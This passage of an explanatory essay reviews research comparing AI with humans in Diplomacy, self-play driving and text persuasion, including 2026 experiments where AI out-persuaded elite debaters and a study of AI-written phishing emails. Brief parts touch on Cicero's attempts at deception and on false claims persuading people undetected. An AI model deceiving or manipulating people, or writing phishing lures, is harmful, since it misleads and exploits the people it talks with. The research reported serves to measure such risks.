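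A program called Diplodocus used this method against 62 people, from beginners to experts, in a 200-game tournament without messages. Two versions finished first and third in the ratings. Cicero, also published in 2022, added a language model that wrote messages to fit its planned moves. It played 40 games in an online league, mostly against people who didn't know it was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

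Cicero's play was strong by human standards but not superhuman, and negotiation may have contributed little to it. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had Cicero play about two dozen more games and studied its messages. It still outplayed people, mainly through strategy, but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

Diplomacy is also much easier to simulate than a business negotiation. Its rules are exact, everyone can see the board, and researchers had tens of thousands of recorded games, so they only had to model the players. A simulation of a supply negotiation would also have to model the buyer's unknown budget and other offers.

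### Half an hour of human driving

The method used in Diplomacy also works for driving, and it may need surprisingly little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave simulated drivers a simple reward of +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. The reward had no term for keeping to the correct side of the road.

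The researchers first trained a small imitation model on recorded human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, penalizing it for departing from the imitation model's choices. To test the policy, they placed it in recorded traffic and counted the collisions that were its fault.

| Training method | Human driving data | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with some practice in simulation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
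| Imitation, with some practice in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |

All the self-play policies had about 63 years of simulated practice. They learned to avoid collisions from this practice, and the short recording of human driving helped them choose among the many ways of doing so. For example, a policy trained without human data squeezed through narrow gaps, while one trained with the penalty waited for other cars to pass. Using 30 hours of human driving instead of three did not further reduce at-fault collisions.

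None of these policies is close to being safe on a road. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so a rate of 0.7% means about one at-fault collision every 21 minutes of driving. The share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with the half-hour of data. The recorded cars couldn't react to the policy, so the test is unfair to it in some scenes and doesn't measure whether real drivers would understand its driving.

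### Persuasion

AI systems have beaten some of the world's best debaters at changing people's minds in text conversations, although neither can practise on an exact simulation of their audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

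In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each kind of persuader moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it than people did.

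| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they made about 54% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

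No individual clearly beat AI either. The best person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But when Hackenburg and colleagues removed that adjustment, fewer people appeared to beat AI than would be expected by chance. On this measure, AI was superhuman in the strict sense, at least compared with the people they tested.

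### Faster and better informed

AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information in the same conversation. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote about 294 words in less than a second. AI also made about 37 factual claims per conversation.

The second experiment included a version of the AI limited to human speed and length. It made only about 12 claims per conversation, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slower version lasted about as many turns as those with the fast one, so the fast one hadn't won simply by holding people's attention for longer.

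Hackenburg and colleagues changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, but such groups also differ in other ways. The average number of accurate claims explained less, at 75%. Participants were also poor at telling which persuaders had told them falsehoods, so many false claims might work nearly as well as accurate ones.

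The result counts against the simulator argument because the AI systems' speed made each conversation more persuasive, though speed alone would not be a counterexample. The AI systems lost their lead when both sides wrote at the same pace, so the result is no evidence that they understood their listeners better than the debaters did.

The models also had some help from real outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed them to rely on information because that strategy had been the most effective in earlier experiments on people. Those results, combined with the huge number of facts the models had learned from human writing, made up for the lack of a simulated audience.

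### Giving money away

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p.

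Most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

The conditions may also have favoured AI. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they couldn't use their voices or faces. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a voter may listen more to a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the persuaders they tested.

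### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion covers only attempts to get people "to act against their own self-interest". The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises earlier tests in which participants lost nothing by changing their minds. It also objects to a test that asked people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

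Both objections apply to the 2026 experiments. Survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, and someone who gives 30p to Save the Children may be glad she did. The experiments therefore don't refute the prediction, but they weaken the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion and that speed gave machines little advantage outside a few tasks. In text conversations about policy, the best debaters were well short of that limit, and speed seems to have been a large part of the reason.

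This doesn't mean that more information would persuade people to harm themselves. Facts about a charity can help a willing donor decide, but someone asked to hand over her savings has good reason to look for facts against doing so. Trust and fear may matter more than facts in that case, and we learn little about either from the experiments.

A direct test that did participants real harm would be unethical, so researchers use harmless imitations. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 people simulated phishing emails that tried to get them to click a link. Emails that AI researched and wrote by itself got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The tie between AI and the experts fits the prediction, but the groups were small, the models are now old, and people who click on a disguised link don't know they are acting against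 their own interest.
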